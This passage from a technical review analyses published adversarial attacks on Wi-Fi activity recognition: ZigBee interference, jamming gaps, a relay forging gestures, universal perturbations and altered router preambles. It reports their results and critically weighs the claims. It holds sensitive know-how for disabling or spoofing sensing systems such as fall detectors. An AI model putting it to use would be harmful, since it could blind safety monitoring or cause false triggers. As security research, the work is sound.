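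A Wi-Fi receiver can't decode ZigBee. If Z is the ZigBee signal at the receiver, then Y = HX + Z + N, and dividing by the known symbols X gives H + Z/X + N/X. The receiver treats the whole sum as the channel. If H is 1 and Z is a tenth as strong as X, the estimated amplitude lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on how the phases line up. The moving hand in the earlier example changed the amplitude by the same amount, but smoothly. The ZigBee signal has no fixed relation to the Wi-Fi symbols, so the error jumps from packet to packet. The attacker can choose the size of the error but not how it changes over time, so the method suits untargeted attacks.

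The interference also has to stay within limits. Huang and colleagues placed a ZigBee source between a Wi-Fi sender and a receiver one metre apart. The average amplitude became more distorted as they increased the interference, but only up to a certain level. Beyond it, the sender waited or the receiver discarded the damaged packets, and the distortion shrank. The attacker therefore observes the CSI with a separate receiver and adjusts the ZigBee device's power, frequency and position step by step, so that the features used for recognition change but the packets can still be decoded.

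In one example, the Doppler spectrum of a clap correlated at 0.16 with that of a push and pull. ZigBee interference raised this to 0.65, higher than the disturbed clap's correlation of 0.37 with an undisturbed clap.

The attacker in this scenario knows the Wi-Fi channel and can listen to packets, but doesn't know how the victim processes them. These assumptions are modest, but they conflict with the search, which uses a threshold for how far the features must change to cause an error. The attacker's receiver is also in a different place from the victim's, so it measures both signals over different paths. In practice, the attacker would have to guess when the interference was strong enough.

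The experiments took place in a room of 3 by 5 metres, with two smartphones 1.5 metres apart as the Wi-Fi devices. For the main test, ten volunteers provided 25,000 seconds of recordings with five activity labels, and the researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings. They also measured the effect of an ordinary ZigBee device that stayed near the phones and did not adapt its power.

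| Condition | Packets received | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No ZigBee signal | 87.6% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.1% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.1% | 53% |
| Both | 47.4% | 59% |

The ordinary device blocked far more packets but did less harm to recognition. Huang and colleagues explain that the packets it disturbed the most never arrived, so those that did were fairly clean. Most packets got through the attacker's weaker but better placed interference, but they arrived distorted. An operator who monitored only network performance would notice the ordinary device and overlook the attacker.

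The network's 53% accuracy was well above the 20% that guessing would give with five equally common labels, though the researchers describe it as "close to random guess". An ordinary ZigBee device lowered accuracy to 76%, so a neighbour's smart home equipment might reduce it considerably without any attacker.

The network mislabelled 61% of the recordings of a person at rest, but less than half of those of waving, clapping, and pushing and pulling. Random distortion looks more like small hand movements than like stillness, so this kind of interference is more likely to make the system detect false movement than miss real movement. Huang and colleagues use the example of a missed fall to show why the attack matters, but they didn't test falls.

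In a proposed stronger version of the attack, the attacker moves to give the interference a Doppler shift. A moving attacker changed the extracted features more than a stationary device did. However, the attacker moved at 2 cm/s, which at 2.4 GHz produces a shift of only 0.16 Hz, compared with 8 Hz for a path whose length changes at 1 m/s. The attacker's changing position is a more likely explanation for the larger effect than the Doppler shift.

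### Gaps in the measurements

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition*, exploit the rule that a Wi-Fi device must wait while the channel is busy. The attacker sends short bursts of standard Wi-Fi signals. During each burst the victim's transmitter stays silent, so the receiver gets no packets and measures no CSI. This is a form of the timed jamming described earlier.

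A two-second activity recorded at 100 packets a second should yield 200 measurements for each subcarrier. Under attack it yields fewer, although the remaining values are genuine. A 60-millisecond gap removes six measurements, enough to lose a full cycle of the 17 Hz variation in the moving-hand example. If the software interpolates across the gap, it replaces that cycle with a smooth line.

Such gaps don't necessarily look suspicious, because they also occur without an attack. Liu and colleagues rebuilt six published recognition systems, collected more than 2,000 undisturbed recordings and found gaps in over half of them. Other networks, imperfect hardware and the person's own body can all cause missing packets. The attacker keeps the number and length of the gaps within the usual range.

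An untargeted attack can use random gaps. The attacker needs to know only which channel the victim uses, and can recognise it by the unusually regular intervals between sensing packets.

The researchers tested four of the rebuilt systems in a laboratory, a home and a hall, with 17 volunteers. Two used simple classifiers (a random forest in WiFall and logistic regression in STFT), and the other two, SignFi and WiLSTM, used neural networks. Liu and colleagues define untargeted success as the fall in accuracy in percentage points, A₀ − A, which differs from all the definitions in the earlier table. For the example in that table, their definition would give 40 percentage points.

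The next table shows the best results for the attacker in the main tests. The accuracy under attack follows from the reported fall.

| System | Labels | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with random gaps | Accuracy from guessing | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFall | 4 activities | 98.5% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| STFT | 6 activities | 99.7% | 16.3% | 16.7% | 55.0% |
| SignFi | 10 hand signs | 97.6% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
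| WiLSTM | 6 activities | 97.3% | 38.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% |

Liu and colleagues summarise their attacks' success rates as 80% for untargeted and 60% for targeted attacks, but these are best cases, not averages. The largest drops in accuracy from untargeted attacks ranged from 58.6 percentage points for WiLSTM to 87.7 for SignFi.

The number of labels also distorts the comparison between systems. The untargeted attack reduced both SignFi and WiFall to the level of guessing, but it appears to work better against SignFi because SignFi has more labels, which makes guessing less accurate. Only WiLSTM kept some of its ability to recognise activities. For targeted attacks, a success rate of 48.5% among ten signs is further above chance than 60% among four activities.

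These averages also don't show how well the system detects falls. With four equally common activities, a classifier would be right 25% of the time whether it labelled every damaged recording "walk", missing every fall, or labelled them all "fall", raising constant false alarms.

To make the system output a chosen label, the attacker has to find the right pattern of gaps. Liu and colleagues write each pattern as a row of ones and zeros that shows which packets get through. A packet is either present or missing, so the attacker can't follow a gradient to a better pattern, and the researchers use a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with random patterns, applies them to recorded activities and scores each one by a classifier's confidence in the desired label. It then copies the best patterns, swaps parts between them, flips a few digits and scores the results again. Each score is based on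 several recordings of the same activity, because no two are identical, and is higher for patterns that still work if they start slightly late.

A real attacker wouldn't have access to the victim's confidence scores. In *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems*, an extended version of the study with 25 volunteers, Liu, He and colleagues propose training a surrogate model on recordings from a similar room. They say in one place that the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's classifier and in another that this isn't necessary.

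Their evidence for the more ambitious claim is limited because the surrogates closely resembled the targets. For example, they designed gaps with a random forest of 100 trees and tested them on one with 50, or designed them with a four-layer neural network and tested them on a five-layer one. Even with such similar models, targeted success was 32.5% to 53.0%, compared with 48.5% to 60.0% in the table.

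Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can detect when an activity starts. The targeted attack also requires knowing which activity is starting, because each pattern is designed to turn one particular activity into another. Neither version of the study addresses this requirement, and someone who sees a person begin to move can't yet tell whether they will sit down or fall.

The attacker's position and power matter less than in the ZigBee attack. The bursts only need to be strong enough to make the victim's transmitter wait, whatever shape they arrive in. Neither distances of up to 28 metres nor a 28 cm concrete wall, tested with the attacker eight metres away, made much difference. In the extended version, raising the victim's packet rate from 100 to as many as 1,000 a second had no clear effect. An ordinary network card was almost as effective as a more expensive programmable radio.

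### A relay that imitates a moving hand

*WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that can make a Wi-Fi system detect a moving hand in an empty room, which an attacker can't do just by removing measurements. The attack uses a full-duplex relay, a radio that receives and sends on the same frequency at the same time. The relay picks up the router's signal and retransmits it almost immediately. The copy reaches the receiver as one more signal path, like an echo from a wall. Since the relay copies the reference symbols along with the rest of the packet, the attacker doesn't have to predict when the next packet will arrive.

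To make the copy look like an echo from something moving, the attacker rotates its phase at the rate a real movement would cause, such as the 17 full circles a second in the moving-hand example. The direction of rotation determines whether the path appears to lengthen or shorten.

The strength of the copy matters as well. When Zhou and colleagues used a weak copy while a volunteer pushed and pulled, the Doppler spectrum still showed the real gesture. As they increased the copy's power, the forged movement hid the real gesture.

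The attack targeted Widar3.0, a gesture recogniser with one transmitter and six receivers. The attacker's relay had a single antenna that radiated in all directions, so all six receivers recorded nearly the same Doppler pattern. The attacker therefore couldn't just play back a recording of the desired gesture, which would require a different pattern at each receiver. Forging several movements at once would also achieve little, because Widar3.0 extracts mainly the dominant one.

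### Why gradients don't reach the transmitter

The attacker now has to find a sequence of Doppler frequencies that Widar3.0 labels as a particular gesture, such as a slide. The gradient methods described earlier work backwards from the label to the input. They use the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in between, so every step needs a usable derivative.

In Widar3.0, several steps lie between the CSI and the neural network. The software removes noise, computes a Doppler spectrum for each receiver and then searches for a body-coordinate velocity profile. This is a grid of 20 by 20 values that describes how the reflected power is distributed over different velocities relative to the person's body. The software chooses the profile that minimises

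mismatch with the six spectra + η · number of non-zero values

where η sets how strongly it prefers a profile with few non-zero values. That number has no useful derivative. For a profile with only two values, (0.3, 0), it is 1. If 0.3 becomes 0.31, it is still 1, so the derivative is zero. If the other value changes from 0 to 0.001, the number jumps to 2, and at the jump the derivative doesn't exist. The attacker needs to know how a slight change in the transmitted signal would affect the label, and the chain rule can't provide that through such a step.

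An attacker could replace these steps with smooth approximations. Zhou and colleagues rejected this option because it requires detailed knowledge of the victim's software, and because an approximation of one system might not fit another. The approximations also wouldn't remove the physical limits. Even with a correct gradient at the neural network's input, the attack could require a velocity profile that a relay with one antenna can't produce.

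Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as a black box. They feed in a simulated Doppler sequence, read the label and confidence score, and try again.

The constant strategy uses a single frequency for the whole gesture. The attacker tries a series of frequencies and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence in the desired label. This takes at most 20 queries, but it can produce only a small range of signals. For example, a push and pull reverses direction halfway through, which a constant frequency can't imitate.

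The greedy strategy divides the gesture into time slots. It finds the best frequency for one slot, then extends the sequence to the neighbouring slots one at a time. This takes about 53 queries on average. The strategy is called greedy because it never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss a better combination.

The first version of the greedy strategy used short slots. It worked well in simulation but succeeded in only 26% of attempts over the air, because rapid frequency changes blurred together in the measured spectrum. For instance, a tenth of a second of signal is too short to separate frequencies less than about 10 Hz apart. The improved version, which starts with two long slots and uses shorter ones only if those fail, succeeded in 74% of attempts in the same comparison.

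### How well the forged gestures worked

Widar3.0 distinguishes six gestures, so there are 30 ways to make it mistake one for another. In simulation, the constant strategy found a working signal for 19 of these, and the greedy strategy for 28. Zhou and colleagues then tested the signals over the air with 15 volunteers in three rooms and recorded 5,382 gestures. The average success rate was 73.64% for the constant strategy and 70.35% for the greedy one.

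These averages leave out the pairs for which the search found no signal. If all 30 pairs count equally and the missing ones count as failures, the greedy strategy is clearly better, with a success rate of about 66% against about 47%. Its published average is lower because it includes nine pairs that only the greedy strategy could attack. It reached 79.15% on the 19 pairs that both strategies could attack, which implies about 52% on the other nine.

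The attack also worked when nobody was making a gesture. In more than 150 attempts, the constant and greedy strategies produced the attacker's desired label in 77.2% and 75.0% of cases, respectively. This would matter in a home where a gesture opens the door, since an attack could succeed while nobody was there.

Forged signals could pass as gestures without resembling real ones. One signal that Widar3.0 labelled as a push and pull had the Doppler pattern of an object that moved away for half a second and then stood still. In Kortz and colleagues' terms, the forgery matched a genuine event only at the inference level. Extra receivers didn't protect Widar3.0, although they should make forgery harder. Its classifier accepted six nearly identical patterns, a combination that a real hand would be unlikely to produce.

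However, Zhou and colleagues did not have a full-duplex relay, the hardest part of the hardware, so they connected the attacker's radio to the victim's transmitter with a cable and had it send a slightly delayed copy of the signal. A real attacker would have to receive the router's signal over the air while transmitting on the same frequency, and cancel out their own much stronger signal. The researchers cite a published device that can forward a signal within 40 nanoseconds, and their attack tolerated delays of up to 150 nanoseconds. They also simulated the extra echoes that a real relay would pick up and found that these did not change the forged Doppler pattern. These results make the attack plausible, but it still needs to be tested with a working relay.

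The attack also depends on the power of the copied signal. It worked when the copy left the attacker's radio with a tenth of the transmitter's power. At a hundredth, it succeeded significantly less often, because one or two of the six receivers no longer recorded the intended pattern. Zhou and colleagues infer from published figures for concrete walls that the attack would be feasible from another room, but they don't report testing this. A relay behind a wall would have to receive the router's signal through the wall and send the copy back through it. If the wall lets through a hundredth of the power, only a ten-thousandth remains after both crossings, and the relay would have to amplify the signal to make up for the loss.

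The researchers describe the attack as black-box because it uses none of the model's internals. However, the attacker still needs the system's confidence scores for dozens of trial signals per pair of gestures. The researchers could build their own copy of Widar3.0 because its code and data are public. For a closed commercial product, an attacker would need to obtain the scores another way or train a surrogate model, and Zhou and colleagues consider it difficult to train one for the whole processing chain. They tested the attack only on Widar3.0.

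### One perturbation for several systems

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the signals for turning different gestures into a slide were almost the same. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes this kind of reuse much further. Its attack, WiIntruder, uses a single perturbation against different models and even different applications.

They argue that sensing systems differ in the features they extract but ultimately derive them from the same two quantities, the amplitude and phase of the CSI. Widar3.0 computes velocity profiles, for instance, while a system called SLNet uses spectrograms that a neural network has enhanced. A perturbation that distorts the CSI itself might therefore disrupt both. In their formulation, the receiver measures

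H + H_Eve · H_δ

where H is the genuine channel, H_δ is the perturbation that the attacker transmits, and H_Eve describes how it changes on the way from the attacker to the receiver. The attacker looks for an H_δ of limited size that pushes the output as far as possible from the correct result. This is an untargeted attack.

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows the models used to design the perturbation but not those under attack. To help the perturbation transfer to the models under attack, they maximise its effect on the features of several models. They search for it using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The search accounts for the distortion likely to affect the signal in transit.

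A defender who had recorded the attack signal could easily recognise it if it never changed. The researchers therefore produce variants with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates new examples, and the other learns to distinguish them from the originals. The attacker switches at random between the variants, all meant to have the same effect.

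Cao and colleagues report that WiIntruder reduced accuracy by 79.6% in activity recognition, 65.2% in breathing monitoring, 68.3% in user authentication and 78.4% in indoor localisation. They conclude that a single perturbation can threaten all these applications.

But systems that use the same input don't necessarily have the same weakness, because each discards a different part of the CSI. If an attacker adds a constant to the CSI, the input to a model that uses raw amplitudes changes, but software that keeps only the changing part removes the constant. People breathe roughly once every three to five seconds, so a breathing monitor tracks variations well below 1 Hz, while the simple gesture classifier described earlier kept only frequencies between 3 and 20 Hz. To disrupt both, a perturbation has to vary in both frequency ranges and divide its limited strength between them.

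Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that perturbations rarely transferred even between networks with the same input, which is also a reason for caution. Their results aren't directly comparable with WiIntruder's, because WiIntruder uses several models to design its perturbation, but the contrast makes independent tests of its universality especially valuable.

The attacker's timing also matters, because the expression H + H_Eve · H_δ holds only if the attacker's symbols overlap with the genuine reference symbols. A small delay τ multiplies the perturbation by e^(−j2πfτ), so its phase changes across the subcarriers. In a 20 MHz channel, a delay of 50 nanoseconds turns the phase through a full circle from one end of the band to the other. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker has no advance notice of when packets will be sent, and they treat timing offsets as distortion that the perturbation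 has to withstand. This approach may work for small offsets. If the attacker's signal misses the preamble, it doesn't change the CSI, and if the attacker transmits continuously, the router may stop sending. A router that alters its own preamble avoids the timing problem.

Cao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for being limited to one model or application. This is true of WiAdv, but less so of the attack with random gaps, which worked on four different classifiers without any adjustment. In the extended version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also tried the random-gap attack on a system that identifies users by their effect on Wi-Fi signals, and the share of strangers' recordings that the system accepted rose from 2.4% to 10.0%. The attack transfers easily between systems because it removes measurements that every system needs, whatever features it computes from them.

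### What the attacker has to get right

The following table compares the requirements. It describes the attacks as their designers present them, including assumptions that they did not test.

| | ZigBee interference | Gaps in the CSI | WiAdv | WiIntruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interference must cover the preambles | None for random gaps; start of the activity for targeted ones | Start and approximate length of the gesture | Overlap with the preambles |
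| Position and power | Tuned to distort packets without blocking them | Strong enough to make the victim's transmitter wait | Copy must dominate the real echoes at the receivers | Within range of the receiver, with a perturbation of limited size |
| Knowledge of the recogniser | None, apart from an assumed threshold | None for random gaps; a surrogate model for targeted ones | Labels and confidence scores | Full knowledge of the models used for the design, not of the target |
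| Output | Any wrong label | Any wrong label or a chosen one | A chosen label | Any wrong result |

Disrupting a recogniser is much easier than making it report a chosen gesture. Random gaps require only an ordinary network card, with no knowledge of the recogniser and no precise timing, and they reduced three out of four systems to guessing. They are therefore the most practical of these attacks for making a recogniser unreliable. An attacker who wants a particular false gesture needs more information and, for WiAdv, hardware that the researchers only imitated.

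The best choice also depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a movement or fake one. Gaps can remove the evidence of a real fall. In an empty room, though, the CSI is nearly constant, so interpolating across a gap gives almost the same values, and a recogniser would report movement only if it mistook the gaps themselves for movement. ZigBee interference can make a resting person appear active, but the attacker doesn't control which activity the system reports. Of these experiments, only the one with WiAdv tested whether a system would report a chosen gesture when nobody was making one.

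## What if the sending device alters its own reference signals?

An attacker who controls the router can change the preambles in every packet it sends, and the change reaches every device that uses those packets for sensing. Because the router produces the preambles itself, this attacker doesn't have to time a separate signal to overlap them, as an outside attacker does.

### Why the receiver accepts a false preamble

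The Wi-Fi standard fixes the reference symbols, so a laptop doesn't check which symbols the router really sent. It compares the received signal with a stored copy. If the stored symbol is x and the router sends x + b, the laptop receives h(x + b) over a channel h, leaving out noise. Dividing by x gives

h(x + b)/x = h + hb/x

With h = 0.8, x = 1 and b = 0.25, the laptop receives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 and estimates the channel as 1.0. It would have received the same signal if the router had sent the correct symbol and the channel had been 1.0, so the laptop can't distinguish the two cases from this measurement. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects the contents of a packet, and the laptop needs the channel estimate before it can decode them.

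In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this relation with two programmable radios. One subcarrier originally had an amplitude of 1.19. The receiver measured 2.35 when they doubled its reference symbol and 3.59 when they tripled it, close to the expected 2.39 and 3.58. They also changed the other subcarriers one at a time.

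Gopalakrishnan and Hailes constrained their perturbations to resemble real echoes, which ruled out changes to single subcarriers. Their attacks succeeded less often under those constraints. That result doesn't limit a router that alters its own reference signals, because the router can multiply each subcarrier by a different factor and choose new factors for the next packet.

In principle, a router could fake movement in an empty room. If it multiplied its reference symbols by a factor that oscillated between 0.9 and 1.1 at 17 cycles per second, the CSI amplitude would vary as it did for the moving hand in the earlier example. Fifty packets a second would be enough to capture this variation. A constant factor wouldn't work, because the CSI of a steady channel would remain steady. The experiments on altered preambles described below all involved people who were moving, so they don't show how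 well this forgery would work.

### One reference symbol, several antennas

The attacker has less control when the laptop has more than one antenna. Suppose the channels to two antennas are h = (0.8, 0.4), and the attacker wants to change the estimates by a = (0.2, −0.1). The first antenna would need b = 0.25 and the second b = −0.25, but both receive the same symbol. The best compromise is the b that brings the actual change hb/x as close as possible to a:

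b = x (h · a)/‖h‖² = (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1)/(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.12/0.8 = 0.15

This changes the estimates by (0.12, 0.06). The first antenna gets 60% of the intended change, and the second gets a change in the wrong direction. The estimates are now 0.92 and 0.46, so the first is still twice the second. The ratio between the antennas stays the same for any b the attacker chooses. Apart from noise, the attack would not change the output of software that used only this ratio.

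GRAW, the system by Kim and colleagues, uses this formula to adapt its perturbations to several antennas. The researchers compared it with a hypothetical attacker who could send a separate reference symbol to each receiving antenna. GRAW needed less than 1.9 dB more strength than this attacker to halve a classifier's accuracy, and less than 0.1 dB more to reduce it to the level of random guessing. Being unable to send separate symbols therefore hinders an attacker little if the goal is only to cause errors, since many different changes will do. Fewer changes will produce a particular label, and Li and colleagues tested chosen labels with a single antenna at each end.

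### What a wrong estimate does to ordinary data

The laptop also uses the channel estimate to read the rest of the packet. The data travel over the real channel, so in the one-antenna example they arrive multiplied by 0.8. The laptop divides them by its false estimate of 1.0 and gets 80% of the values the router sent.

How much this matters depends on how densely the router packs the data. In the simplest mode, the laptop only has to tell +1 from −1, and 0.8 is still positive. A faster mode, 16-QAM, sends two components at a time, each at one of four levels (−3, −1, 1 or 3). A 3 becomes 2.4, which is still closest to 3, so the laptop reads it correctly. 64-QAM is faster still and uses eight levels for each component, from −7 to 7 in steps of 2. A 7 becomes 5.6, which is closer to 5, so the laptop misreads it. Error-correcting codes can repair some mistakes, and a router can switch to a slower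 mode when too many packets fail, so the user may notice a slower connection before losing it.

A very small reference symbol is also risky because noise then makes up more of the estimate. In simulations by Li and colleagues, packet errors increased as the reference symbols shrank. If x + b were negative, the data would change sign and even the simplest mode would fail. The researchers therefore kept every factor between 0.5 and 3.

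A sender can avoid the mismatch by altering the whole packet instead of only the preamble. Shankar and Chakraborty (2025), in *Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing*, propose passing the complete signal through a filter before transmission. If the filter multiplies everything by 1.25, the laptop estimates the channel as 1.0 and the data also arrive multiplied by 1.0, so division restores the correct values. Any subcarrier the filter weakens is still more exposed to noise. The researchers want to stop an eavesdropper from working out its own position among 100 places in a room, and their method reduced its accuracy from 98% to 17%. They applied the changes to recorded CSI and left open how to implement them on Wi-Fi hardware. Because they studied localisation, the result is only weak evidence about activity recognition, but the principle would be the same.

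### Making the system report a chosen activity

Li and colleagues altered preambles to make a recogniser output a label the attacker chose. They started with a copy of the victim's neural network and recordings of people performing different activities. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to search for a small change to the CSI that produced the desired label, then adjusted it on one recording after another until it worked for most of them. The attacker therefore needs one such change per label and doesn't have to know what the person is doing, unlike in the targeted attack with gaps.

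A perturbation that works on one set of recordings may fail when furniture moves or the hardware behaves slightly differently. To prepare for this, Li and colleagues recorded the CSI of the empty room at different times of day and added random samples of it while searching for the perturbation. Finally, they converted the perturbation into a factor for each reference symbol.

The experiments ran for three months in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony, with 35 volunteers. The two radios stood two metres apart. The researchers first made 19,620 recordings, without an attack, of the volunteers kicking, pushing, raising their arms, sitting, squatting and walking. The recogniser labelled activities with 96.57% accuracy. The researchers then transmitted the altered preambles while volunteers repeated the six activities.

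The recogniser gave the attacker's chosen label in 90.47% of cases on average, compared with 0.58% without the attack. The success rate was between 88% and 92% in all three places, and 65% for the hardest combination of real and false activity. When the researchers edited the recordings directly, the success rate was close to 100%. Sending the perturbation over the air therefore reduced it only slightly, probably because the perturbation travels inside the genuine signal and doesn't have to cross a second, unknown channel.

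This is the clearest demonstration so far of control over an activity label. But the attacker had an exact copy of the recogniser. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because many systems build on models that are available online. They also tested what happens when the attacker has to use a surrogate:

| Difference between surrogate and target | Success in producing the chosen label |
|---|---|
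| None | 98% |
| Same type of network, trained on other people | 66.0% |
| Three convolutional layers against two | 49.1% |
| Convolutional network against an LSTM | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network against a transformer | 20.0% |

The convolutional networks are the same type as LeNet, and the LSTM and the transformer resemble the BiLSTM and TimeSformer in the earlier test. The 98% in the top row matches the result from the tests on edited recordings rather than the over-the-air tests, so the other rows probably also leave out losses on the radio link.

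Li and colleagues point out that even the lowest figures are above the 18% they expect from guessing. This is weak evidence that an attacker can choose the label, because a broken classifier that always answered "squat" would still succeed whenever "squat" was the desired label, or about one time in six over all six labels. The result for the transformer is compatible with an attack that causes errors without controlling which label the recogniser gives. Success also depended on the search method. In a smaller test with five volunteers, the fast gradient sign method produced the chosen label in 64% of cases, compared with 93% for Carlini and Wagner's method.

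The researchers illustrate the danger with a fall mistaken for watching television. None of their six activities was a fall, so the 90% isn't a rate of missed falls.

### Was this the first physical attack?

IS-WARS used ZigBee interference against a neural network in 2021, and WiAdv forged gestures over the air in 2022. Both predate the attack that Li and colleagues call the first physical attack on Wi-Fi sensing based on deep learning. IS-WARS also predates the timed jamming attack by Liu and colleagues, which the survey by Han and colleagues calls the first physical-world attack on Wi-Fi activity recognition.

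Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues describe their contribution more narrowly, as the first attack that is physical, universal and unnoticeable to the user. They argue that earlier attacks disturbed the channel and so caused obvious packet losses. In their own tests, packet loss rose from 14.24% to 16.23% under the attack. But the ZigBee attack by Huang and colleagues also caused the loss of only a few per cent of packets, so a small impact on traffic was not new. The preamble attack is distinctive because it produces a chosen activity label with a change made entirely at the sender.

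The loss figures also don't prove that users wouldn't notice the attack. A connection that loses one packet in seven over two metres is already poor before the attack. If the attack added the same two percentage points to a link that normally loses 1%, the losses would triple. But the altered preambles might affect a link with a stronger signal less, so only a test on a good connection could show whether users would notice.

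### Choosing a perturbation before the activity ends

The usual gradient methods need the complete recording, but a router must send each preamble before the person's next movements can be recorded. According to Kim and colleagues, the method used by Li and colleagues only partly solves this problem. The perturbation is sent in the packet, so it always coincides with the preamble, but its pattern over time still has to align with the segment of CSI that the recogniser analyses.

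GRAW does most of its computation before the attack. Kim and colleagues trained a BiLSTM as a surrogate on labelled recordings and used its gradients to compute a perturbation for each complete recording. Each perturbation is what a router should add at every moment if it knew the future. They then trained a second network, the generator, to predict these perturbations from the past alone. Its input is the five most recent CSI measurements, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 measurements a second.

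Kim and colleagues trained the generator with generative adversarial imitation learning. Much as in WiIntruder, the generator is trained against another network, which here learns to distinguish the generator's perturbations from the examples, given the recent CSI. The alternative, behavioural cloning, trains the generator to copy the examples, and it tends to fail in situations they don't cover. In a test with recordings from different rooms, the adversarially trained generator reduced the classifier's accuracy by 75% with a perturbation 6 dB weaker than behavioural cloning needed.

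The router also needs to know the CSI at the device it wants to mislead. It can't read this directly, so it relies on reciprocity, meaning that a radio path changes a signal in the same way in both directions. The router can therefore estimate its channel to the device from any packet the device sends it, but not if the device only listens. When someone is moving at 1.5 m/s, the estimate stays accurate for about 20 milliseconds at 5 GHz, so the device has to send packets often.

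Because GRAW's generator processes only a tenth of a second at a time, it spreads its perturbation fairly evenly over the activity. The methods that use complete recordings concentrate theirs on the moments that most affect the surrogate's output, and a target that analyses a different part of the activity may miss those moments. The even spread explains how GRAW can work without information about the recogniser's timing.

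### How well GRAW worked

Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on three sets of recordings:

| Dataset | People | Places | Activities | Antennas (sending, receiving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1, 3 |
| JAR | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |
| RUAR, recorded by the researchers | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2, 2 |

They attacked seven classifiers, one of the same type as the surrogate and six others, including a random forest and a transformer. Two of the six used short-time Fourier transforms, so this evaluation covers Doppler features, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes had left out. GRAW reduced the accuracy of all seven to the level of guessing. None of the other preamble attacks in the comparison did this, including the one by Li and colleagues.

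That comparison has limits. Kim and colleagues had to resample the recordings and add their own multi-antenna formula to make the older attack fit. They measured the loss of accuracy, whereas the older attack's main achievement was making the system output a label the attacker chose. They also left out attacks that create gaps in the CSI.

GRAW is an untargeted attack, but the errors it causes are unevenly distributed among the labels. On the RUAR recordings, the classifier labelled most of the disturbed activities "turn". An attacker who knew this could exploit it, though the researchers don't explain how to predict which label will dominate in a new system.

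Most of these results come from calculations on recorded CSI. For a live test, Kim and colleagues ran the generator on programmable radios with two antennas at each end. The generator computed each perturbation in 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 dB, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 50% in relative terms, while 99.7% of the packets arrived intact. The loss broadly matched the calculations, but was larger than calculated for weak perturbations.

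A classifier is still useful after a relative accuracy loss of 50%. If it started at 93%, about the surrogates' average, it would be right 46.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five activities. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing required a ratio of −2 dB.

### How strong is −4 dB?

The minus sign may suggest a tiny change. The ratio compares the amplitudes of the added signal and the reference symbol, but Kim and colleagues give no formula for converting it to decibels. Engineers normally convert an amplitude ratio with 20 · log₁₀, which also fits the power-based calculations elsewhere in the paper. On that convention, −4 dB is

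10^(−4/20) ≈ 0.63

The added signal's amplitude is then 63% of the reference symbol's. If the researchers applied 10 · log₁₀ to the amplitude instead, the figure would be 10^(−4/10) ≈ 40%.

Growing or shrinking a reference symbol by 63% is a large change compared with the moving hand in the earlier example, which altered the CSI amplitude by 10%. The channel looks 1.63 times as strong as it is when the symbol grows, and 0.37 times as strong when it shrinks. Someone who inspected the CSI would have a good chance of seeing this, but the attack is subtle for a user who judges the connection only by whether packets arrive.

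Whether the laptop can still decode the data also depends on the link's speed. If a reference symbol is 63% too large, a 3 in 16-QAM becomes 3/1.63 ≈ 1.8, and the laptop reads it as a 1. If the symbol is 40% too large, the 3 becomes about 2.1, which the laptop barely still reads as a 3. A packet success rate of 99.7% at one setting therefore doesn't show that the link could still use its fastest modes.

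The errors were also unevenly spread. At −4 dB, about 3 in 10,000 bits were wrong, but almost all of the 8,000-bit packets arrived without an error. If the errors had occurred independently, only (1 − 0.0003)^8000, or about 9%, of the packets would have been error-free. The errors were concentrated in a few packets whose channel estimates had failed badly. Some of these had nearly half their bits wrong, which is no better than random data.

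At −3 dB, a slightly stronger perturbation, the share of failed packets rose from 0.3% to 3.7%. Kim and colleagues report that the link could remain reliable up to +2 dB if both antennas carried the same data, which is well beyond the −2 dB needed to reduce the classifier to guessing. But the link would be slower, because the antennas couldn't carry two separate streams. They write that strong perturbations "noticeably degrade link quality" and recommend switching GRAW on only when necessary.

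### Who can alter a preamble?

Kim and colleagues propose GRAW as privacy protection that runs on the user's own router. An earlier version, from 2025, reversed the roles, with the user's device altering its preambles to mislead a classifier on the router. In GRAW, users would switch on the protection manually and tell the system when an activity takes place. Automatic activation would require detecting a hidden recogniser, which the researchers say is not yet feasible. GRAW also can't yet avoid disrupting a legitimate sensing device in the same home.

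A hostile attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the transmitter. Li and colleagues suggest breaking into a router with a factory-default password, sending it a false update, or disguising malicious firmware as a new version of open-source router software such as OpenWRT. Kim and colleagues contradict the premise of the last method, writing that ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't give software access to the preamble and that OpenWRT and similar firmware don't expose it either. They expect that chip and router manufacturers will have to build GRAW into their products.

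The experiments support Kim and colleagues on this point, since both teams used programmable radios to send and receive, and neither modified a commercial router. Computing power is a smaller problem, because the GRAW generator uses at most 1.3 MB of memory and would add an estimated 0.1 W to a typical router's power consumption. An attacker could bring a programmable radio into the building, but the victim's system would have to use that radio's packets for sensing. Otherwise, the attacker would need much more than a stolen router password, either control of the chip's internal software or help from its manufacturer.

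## Can a programmable reflecting surface fabricate a movement?

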